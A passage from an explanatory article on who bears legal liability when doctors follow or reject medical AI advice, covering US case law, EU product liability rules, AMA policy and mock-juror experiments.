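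| The AI recommends | The advice is | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | Right | No injury | Injury, liable |
| Ordinary care | Wrong | Injury, not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care | Right | No injury | Injury, not liable |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Injury, liable | No injury |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both she departed from ordinary practice. Suppose a program recommends twice the usual dose of an antibiotic based on a patient's test results. If the doctor gives the double dose and it damages his kidneys, he has a strong case against her. If she gives the usual dose and he dies because it was too low, his family has a weak case, even though the program was right.

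This gives doctors a reason to ignore good advice. If a program recommends unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, a doctor who always follows it injures 20 patients, all of whom could sue her with some hope of winning. A doctor who always rejects it injures 80, few of whom could win. Rejecting the advice is legally safer for the doctor, but it injures 60 more people. Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI* concludes from Price and colleagues' paper that the safest way to use AI is to confirm what doctors already do, but an AI used only this way can't improve the doctor's plan.

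The scheme also makes it harder for doctors to depart from ordinary care for a patient's sake. HealthExec notes that a physician who rejects an AI's standard recommendation in order to personalize treatment is more likely to be sued if the patient is harmed. Parsons and Rodman consider such departures good medicine, and the law can allow them, since a competent doctor considers a patient's wishes. But the doctor would need to record her reasons, because the software's recommendation will probably be in the file.

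Real cases are harder to classify than those in the table, because doctors often disagree about what ordinary practice is and a court may accept more than one approach as competent.

### If using AI becomes ordinary care

Price and colleagues expected that doctors would first be able to defend unusual treatment by pointing to the AI's advice, and only much later face liability for rejecting it. The defense requires evidence that the program is reliable and that other careful doctors trust it. Liability for rejecting the advice requires expert witnesses to testify that a competent doctor would have used the program, as she would order a blood test.

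Courts can also require more of doctors than their profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although specialists did not routinely test people that young. The test was cheap and harmless, and it would have caught the disease. A lawyer could make the same argument about an AI program that costs little to run and would have flagged a tumor. However, the decision remains unusual, and courts still mostly judge doctors by what other doctors do.

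A new standard would reverse the incentives in the example of the 100 patients. The doctor who always rejected the advice would face up to 80 strong claims, and the one who always followed it would have a defense in the other 20. These patients would be better off, but a tired doctor would also have a legal reason to approve everything, including errors she might have caught. A more sensible standard would require her to consult the program but let her reject its advice for a good reason. Researchers have begun to use mock juries to test whether jurors would apply such a standard fairly.

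### What the HeartWise case decided

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, November 2026) cites an Alabama wrongful-death case as an example of a lawsuit over medical algorithms. Bettelheim writes that the company behind the software escaped liability because, under its license, doctors had the last word on patients' care. The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 opinion, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), is more complicated than that account.

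Joshua Sampson was 29 and wanted his heart checked because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. In August 2015 he went to a clinic owned by two family doctors, which licensed a screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labeled each result normal or abnormal. His report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on October 5 of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart disease.

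His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. The negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because the license gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded that interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients to specialists were the doctors' job. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the rules in its software.

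She had not accused HeartWise of failing at either task, and she had no evidence that it had. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, saying that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but she had not claimed this in her complaint, and her experts had not said it either. The court also held that she was really complaining about medical care. Alabama's malpractice statute governs such complaints, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

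The license therefore limited what HeartWise had agreed to do, but it did not waive the patient's rights. The court accepted that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. Sampson's widow lost, but a future plaintiff might win by showing that a developer's software used the wrong threshold for a normal heart.

The court also allowed two claims to continue that Bettelheim does not mention. The first was that HeartWise's website had misled Sampson about what the program could do. HeartWise told the court that the program only screened patients and did not diagnose them, but its brochure promised that it "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A developer whose contracts leave every decision to doctors may still be liable for what it tells patients in its advertising. The second was the negligence claim against the doctors and their clinic,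 which the trial judge had dismissed even though they had never asked for its dismissal.

One of the doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. HeartWise had apparently received only the measurements. The contract gave the doctors final authority but could not ensure that they used it.

The case is a weak precedent for modern AI because the software compared measurements with fixed rules, and the court decided only which claims could go forward, not who was liable for the death. The lawsuit took more than five years to reach that ruling.

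### How the doctor's role protects the developer

A developer has other defenses that depend on the doctor. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor, as the "learned intermediary", weighs the risk for each patient. If the maker of an X-ray program warns radiologists that the program often misses collapsed lungs in patients who are lying down, a patient whose radiologist ignored the warning will struggle to sue the maker for failing to warn.

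The doctrine applies only if the warning is adequate. A general instruction to verify every output arguably isn't adequate, because it doesn't tell the doctor which outputs to doubt. A warning also doesn't normally excuse a defective design.

The learned intermediary doctrine also requires a doctor between the software and the patient. No doctor fills that role once Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions without first getting a doctor's approval. A developer therefore has a legal reason to keep a doctor in the loop even if the doctor's review adds more errors than it removes. Digital Diagnostics gave up some of the doctrine's protection when it accepted liability for its autonomous eye test, which is one reason the arrangement is so unusual.

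Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a program for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a consumer chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to medical AI, because a wrong diagnosis could count as a design fault or as bad information.

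Even if the software counts as a product, many states require the patient to show that a safer design was possible. That is straightforward when a device lacks an alarm but hard for a statistical model, because a version that caught the patient's tumor might have missed someone else's.

The FDA's review also affects these claims. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the maker of a device with full premarket approval is immune from many state-law claims. Devices such as UpDoc's insulin app, which the FDA cleared because it resembles an existing product, give their makers much less protection. A developer that avoids review because its decision-support software is exempt gives up this possible defense.

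A contract can change who pays after a patient wins a lawsuit. In an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so a hospital that signed one with a software vendor might have to pay for a fault that only the vendor could have found. Bruce reports that the AMA's October liability framework targets these clauses.

### When the hospital pays

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of the doctors and nurses it employs. Many American doctors are independent contractors, but a court may still hold the hospital responsible if patients reasonably believed the doctors were its employees.

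Hospitals can also be liable for their own negligence. Since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case, many American courts have held that a hospital owes patients its own duty of care, which can include providing safe equipment and supervising treatment. With AI, this duty could cover choosing a program, testing it on local patients, training staff and checking the program after each update. The pneumonia algorithm that failed outside its original hospital shows why local testing matters.

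A federal antidiscrimination rule also requires hospitals and physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, including AI, according to the AMA, which opposed the rule when it was proposed. An individual doctor would have difficulty doing this, because she would need results from many patients to learn that a program works less well for Black women than for white men.

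When a program has a persistent fault, the best argument for suing the hospital is that it chose the software, sees results from all its patients and can switch the program off. The argument is weaker when the program worked as expected and one doctor ignored an obvious mistake.

### Why so few cases exist

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. But few of these rulings concern medical care. No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether a doctor was negligent for following or rejecting an AI's diagnosis.

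The better-known health lawsuit of that period, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is about insurance. Families allege that the insurer used an algorithm to cut off payment for care after hospital stays. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims continue. Those claims depend on what the insurer promised its customers, so they are of little help in determining a doctor's duty to a patient.

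AI may harm patients more often than the shortage of cases suggests, because most malpractice claims end without a published opinion and many settlements are confidential. Cases that reach a high court are old by then, as HeartWise was. A patient may also never learn that AI had a part in the decision. For now, lawyers advising doctors have to reason from cases about drugs, devices and older software, as Price and colleagues did in 2019.

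### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still working out. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law.

If an X-ray program misses a collapsed lung and the patient nearly dies and sues the manufacturer, he must show that the program was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

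A missed diagnosis doesn't by itself prove that a program is defective. If the company said its program finds 90% of collapsed lungs, and it does, people can't expect it to find them all. But a court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed in that purpose, which gives the patient an argument that the program is defective.

Most of the evidence a claimant needs is likely to be in the company's files. Under the directive, once the claimant has shown the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of known faults. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.

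If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. The court also presumes this if the patient proves that the program obviously malfunctioned or violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once the AI Act's oversight requirements apply to medical devices in August 2028, those rules could include Article 14. A company whose program gave radiologists no way to override it might then have to prove that the program was not defective.

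The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. This should help patients when an AI's workings are hard to explain. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Two further provisions limit how much a doctor's involvement protects a developer. If a defect and a radiologist's carelessness together caused the injury, the company still owes the patient full compensation, although it may recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A contract also cannot limit the company's liability to the injured person. Under these rules, HeartWise's license would not have protected it from liability for a defect, but Sampson's widow would still have had to establish that there was one.

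The directive also covers defects that appear after sale, if they come from the manufacturer's updates or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It does not cover doctors or hospitals that only use a product. But a hospital that writes its own program may count as a manufacturer, which would partly make up for the gap that lets such programs avoid the AI Act's rules.

National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made some of these claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient may therefore find it easier to prove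 a case against the company that made the software than against the hospital that used it badly.

### The AMA asks for a shield

In November 2026, the AMA called for US federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires the use of a product, the AMA wants that organization held responsible for harmful errors.

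The request builds on the AMA's response to the federal government's 2025 AI action plan, which asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. In its autumn issue brief, the AMA argued that doctors shouldn't be responsible for preventing clinical AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

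The AMA's examples are reasonable. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might be unable to check what information it used. Legal and medical experts also told Bettelheim that triage software could misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor's knowledge. It would be unfair to blame the doctor for a decision she didn't know about.

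Hospitals and device makers have mostly addressed how AI should be evaluated and monitored, rather than whether doctors should be shielded from liability. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI, because its opacity makes flaws hard to find. That may be fair for faults in the model, but a vendor can't easily see whether a hospital's staff have time to read the alerts. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid burdensome monitoring that doesn't account for a product's risk.

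Bettelheim quotes no patients' lawyers, but they could object that if a law protects the doctor and the patient can't prove a defect in the software, nobody compensates the patient. Compulsory insurance would help if the developer went bankrupt, but not if the patient lost the case. The threat of a lawsuit may also give doctors a reason to check the AI's work, and protecting them from liability would weaken that incentive. Patients would be better off if the law combined this protection with strict liability for developers, or with a fund that compensates people without proof of fault, as vaccine injury programs do.

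### Final authority without final liability

The AMA also insists that doctors stay in charge. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in June that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (*AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, Physicians Practice, 2026). A speaker on an AMA panel went further and told physicians who use AI that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" (*AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, Medical Economics). The World Medical Association's statement has a similar tension between physicians' final responsibility and shared liability.

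Doctors can have both final authority and a liability shield if the shield covers only AI errors that no reasonable doctor would have caught. A doctor's review offers no protection against those errors, so they weaken the case for giving her final authority. Her review does serve a purpose when a reasonable doctor would have caught the error, and she should be held responsible for doing it badly. The AMA can fairly ask for a shield against errors that no reasonable doctor would have caught, but it can't also cite them as a reason to require a doctor's approval.

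The phrase "as intended" makes the shield hard to apply. If a product's instructions tell the doctor to verify every output independently, a developer could argue that any doctor who missed an error had not used the product as intended. The shield would then protect almost nobody. If "as intended" only means using the product on the right kind of patient, the shield would protect a doctor who approved 400 outputs a day without reading them. A clearer law would protect a doctor who checked the output as carefully as a competent colleague would. Negligence law already does this in principle, so the clearer law would mainly end weak claims faster and with more certainty.

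The AMA's argument is stronger when the tools are compulsory. A hospital that requires doctors to use a program and gives them thirty seconds for each output has taken away much of the control that would justify blaming them.

#### The moral crumple zone

Doctors fear an injustice that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The term is close to "liability sponge", which Crootof and colleagues borrow from Elish's earlier work with Tim Hwang, but it places more emphasis on what the blame conceals.

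One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They put the plane into a stall and did not recover. The pilots made errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over after the sensors had already failed.

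A radiologist could be in a similar position if she has relied on a program for years and it fails on the one image that matters. Negligence law should excuse her if a competent colleague would have made the same mistake, but the hospital's insurer may still prefer to settle. American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database, which hospitals check before they let the doctor practise there. Hospitals have no similar database to check before they buy a company's software.

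The idea doesn't fit every case in which a doctor takes the blame. Sampson's doctors chose the screening program, decided which patients to screen, and could have had someone interpret the ultrasound images. If a jury found them negligent, it would be blaming people who had real control. To decide whether a doctor had that control, a court would need to know how much time, information and freedom to disagree she had, as well as whether she signed the order.

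### Telling patients that AI took part

Lack of informed consent is a separate ground for a lawsuit. A doctor must tell patients what they need to know to accept or refuse treatment, and a patient may have a claim if the doctor hid something important, even if the treatment was competent. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* that this duty should cover the part AI played in a diagnosis or a choice of treatment.

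Rodriguez imagines a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumor. Weeks later, she learns that an algorithm had ruled out the tumor. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 federal appeals court decision that many states follow, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Courts already care who makes a medical judgment when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part or an outside company reads a scan. Rodriguez thinks the same principle applies when a machine contributes to the judgment.

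The proposed rule would require disclosure when AI becomes a "meaningful participant" in a judgment and not just a background tool. It would not require the doctor to explain how the AI works, and it would not give patients a right to refuse the AI. The World Medical Association's position goes further on refusal and would let patients ask for a human-only assessment where feasible.

It would be hard to decide which uses of AI patients should be told about. A program that only reorders a radiologist's list of images can still delay a diagnosis by hours. If hospitals added a line about AI to every consent form, patients would learn almost nothing from it.

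Lawsuits under the rule would also be hard to win. In an informed consent case, the patient must usually show that she, or a reasonable person in her place, would have chosen differently if the doctor had told her about the AI. Many patients would have accepted the MRI reading anyway, particularly if the AI was more accurate than the radiologist. The rule is therefore easier to justify as a way to respect patients than as a way to compensate them.

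Since 2025, California has required health care providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose it, even though they must also review the records it produces. California's exception treats a reviewed message as the professional's own, which is questionable if she spent only a few seconds on it.

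Telling patients that AI was used would also affect whom they sue. A patient who doesn't know that software read her scan will probably sue only the doctor who signed the report. If she knows, her lawyer can ask for the software's test results and consider suing its developer or the hospital.

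## Experiments with mock jurors

Courts have decided very few cases about doctors who followed or rejected an AI's advice, so researchers describe invented cases to members of the public and ask whether the doctor was at fault. The answers are also relevant to claims that never reach a jury, because lawyers settle those partly based on what they think a jury would do.

### Accepting or rejecting a dose

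According to Price and colleagues, a doctor is legally safest giving standard care, whatever the AI recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether potential jurors agree in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults who matched the population by age, race and sex. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a program, Oncology-AI, to suggest chemotherapy doses. The program recommended either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

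In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. The table gives the average ratings. A higher rating means less blame.

| AI recommends | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
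|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give an unusual dose slightly worse than one who followed it, and in 2023 they rated the two about equally. If they had cared only about standard care, they would have rated the two doctors who gave the standard dose highest, including the one who rejected the AI's advice. In every group, the doctor who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice was rated lowest. Tobia and colleagues conclude that jurors give doctors credit both for standard care and for following the AI. If so, rejecting unusual advice protects a doctor less than Price and colleagues expected.

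The German physicians' views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The physicians thought it equally reasonable to accept either recommendation. However, they all came from four university hospitals and may be unusually comfortable with new technology.

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that the American pattern held up over time, but it also became much weaker. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Perhaps people had seen more of AI's mistakes by then, or the two samples differed in some other way. The 2020 study excluded about a third of its participants and the 2023 study nearly half of its Americans, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks, which courts don't give jurors. The 2020 results held when the researchers put the excluded participants back in.

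The experiment can't fully separate disagreeing with the AI from being wrong. Every patient was harmed, so the doctors who accepted the AI's advice had followed wrong advice, and those who rejected it had overruled correct advice. Real juries see the same skewed selection of cases, because a patient has no reason to sue a doctor whose override saved him. The overrides that reach court are mostly the ones that seem to have gone badly.

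### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Tobia and colleagues had no version of the case without AI, so they couldn't show whether its presence helps or hurts a doctor. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues included one in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. They gave 1,334 adults in the United States one of two cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality. For 652 participants it was a brain bleed that led to irreversible brain damage, and for 682 it was a lung cancer that killed the patient. All participants answered one question, quoted by Cheng and Shroff (2025) in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share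 who sided with the plaintiff in each version.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

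An AI that also missed the abnormality did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, the share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff was 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI for the bleed, and 13 points higher for the cancer.

Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case it moved opinion the same way, but the effect was small enough that it could be chance. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and sympathize with the radiologist once they learn otherwise. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI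 sound very reliable. Participants given the 1% figure may instead have reasoned that if such a good program also missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

The penalty may not be specific to AI. Jurors might be just as hard on a radiologist who ignored a colleague's warning, but the study did not test this.

If AI helps a radiologist make fewer mistakes, it could reduce her total legal risk even while making it much riskier to disagree with any particular flag. Suppose that without AI she makes ten mistakes like the missed bleed and all ten patients sue. At 56.3%, she loses between five and six of the cases. With AI, she catches four of the ten bleeds, and the AI flagged three of the six she still misses. At the rates in the table, she loses fewer than four cases.

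### Reading the scan twice

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group tested a possible defense with 282 participants, again using the brain bleed case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a CT scan to check for bleeding, which the clot-dissolving drug t-PA would make worse. The AI flags the scan, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the drug causes irreversible damage.

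In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the plaintiff. The 74.7% is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, which makes the AI penalty more credible, while the 52.9% is about what the group had found for a radiologist without AI.

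The study can't show whether participants valued the extra look or the radiologist forming her own opinion first. It also doesn't show that reading twice is safer for patients. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were no more accurate overall. A hospital could therefore adopt this routine and make a better impression on a future jury without missing fewer bleeds. The routine would also take more of its radiologists' time, which hospitals often buy AI to save.

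### Why the blame moves to the doctor

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argue that people blame the doctor because they see the human operator as having control over the technology, and "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" as a result (quoted in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The article does not report an experiment, but it cites research in which people held physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators.

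According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the researchers call the result an almost "superhuman" burden, because doctors must decide when to trust the AI, often without knowing how it reached its answer. They want hospitals to record when AI advice proves right or wrong and share the results with doctors, who could also practise on simulated patients. Such feedback would address the cause more directly than telling doctors to be careful, because doctors can't know when to trust a program without learning how its past advice turned out.

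A 2026 Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, found a similar pattern in views on who is responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis. Respondents could name more than one party, and 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution.

Hospitals don't escape blame, however. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with about 900 people, most of them British. In the second, participants rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.59 on average when AI alone had caused the harm and 4.82 when a doctor alone had. When a doctor reviewed the AI's output or built on it, the rating was 5.38, not clearly lower than for AI alone. It fell to 4.87 only when the doctor combined the AI's input with her own independent assessment.

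Having the usual kind of human in the loop may therefore do little for a hospital's reputation. Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is good advice if the collaboration is real, but a hospital that exaggerated the doctor's role would mainly make it easier for a future jury to blame the doctor.

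### How far this is from a trial

Participants in the American experiments read a short description of a case online and answered without a trial, a judge, opposing experts or other jurors. More than half sided with the plaintiff even when the radiologist had used no AI, whereas doctors win most of the malpractice cases that reach American juries. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of verdicts. The differences between versions of the description are more informative, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random.

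Deliberation could widen those differences. If juries of twelve were drawn from people like those in the brain bleed study, about 56% would begin with a majority for the plaintiff when no AI was used, compared with about 92% when the AI had flagged the bleed. Juries often reach the verdict their initial majority favored, though a doubtful juror sometimes persuades the rest.

The mock jurors heard one number, which nobody disputed. In a real trial, expert witnesses could help either side. A defense expert could explain that half of the AI's flags are false alarms, but that figure depends on the patients as well as the software. For example, if a program catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of normal scans, about half of its flags are false when one patient in 20 has a bleed, and about 85% are false when one in 100 does. The defense would therefore need figures from the hospital in the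 case, and the plaintiff's lawyer could answer that the program catches nine bleeds in ten.

In a real trial, jurors would probably also see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote about malpractice, on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and even laypeople can see it. An AI's mark on the image might make the miss even harder to excuse.

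The cases also cover very little of medicine. The American studies used one cancer drug and two kinds of missed finding on a scan, and a jury might treat a family doctor who ignored a chatbot differently.

### The price of disagreeing

Suppose the AI flags bleeding on 100 scans of possible stroke patients, and half of the flags are false alarms. The radiologist is confident that 40 of the scans show no bleed, and she is right about 39. If she overrides all 40 flags, one patient may get t-PA and bleed, and his lawyer can show the jury that the AI had warned her. If she orders more imaging in all 40 cases, she protects that patient and herself, but the other 39 have to wait for t-PA, which becomes less effective with delay.

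One prevented bleed may well be worth 39 delays. But almost all of the radiologist's own legal risk comes from overriding the AI. A patient who recovers badly because of a delay may never find out why, and if he sues, the results from Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors will be more lenient toward a doctor who followed the AI's advice.

Bernstein told Bettelheim that doctors may respond with more "defensive medicine", tests and scans ordered mainly to protect themselves. His co-author Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives to go along with the AI, since a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court, and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests. This is plausible, since more than half of the breast radiologists in a survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*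 reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But the mock-juror studies measured what jurors think, not how many tests doctors order.

A doctor could also protect herself by not asking the AI at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) pointed out that doctors who consult AI about a very uncertain case and then depart from its advice may face legal risk. A second opinion would often help most in such cases.

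Fear of a lawsuit can lower both *c* and *f*, as automation bias does, even if the doctor trusts the AI no more than before. This may help patients if the AI is much more accurate than she is. But laws such as Article 14 let her override the AI because her judgment is supposed to be independent, and fear of a lawsuit may keep her from doing so when she disagrees with it. That would make the agreement rates that Utah relies on even weaker evidence.

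Some institutions have written the penalty into their rules. At a hospital in Shenzhen, China, a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation "bears liability for any resulting harm", according to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and outside experts review how to share the liability. These rules give doctors there a clear reason to agree with the software when they are unsure.

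Making doctors more responsible may not make them more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians in China ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians told they bore full responsibility diagnosed 59.6% of cases correctly, compared with 59.2% for those given no such statement. Those reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right. Each group had only 24 people, and none of them could be sued. The reminded physicians also changed their diagnoses more often than the group given no statement, so the reminder may have worked mainly by getting them to accept good advice.
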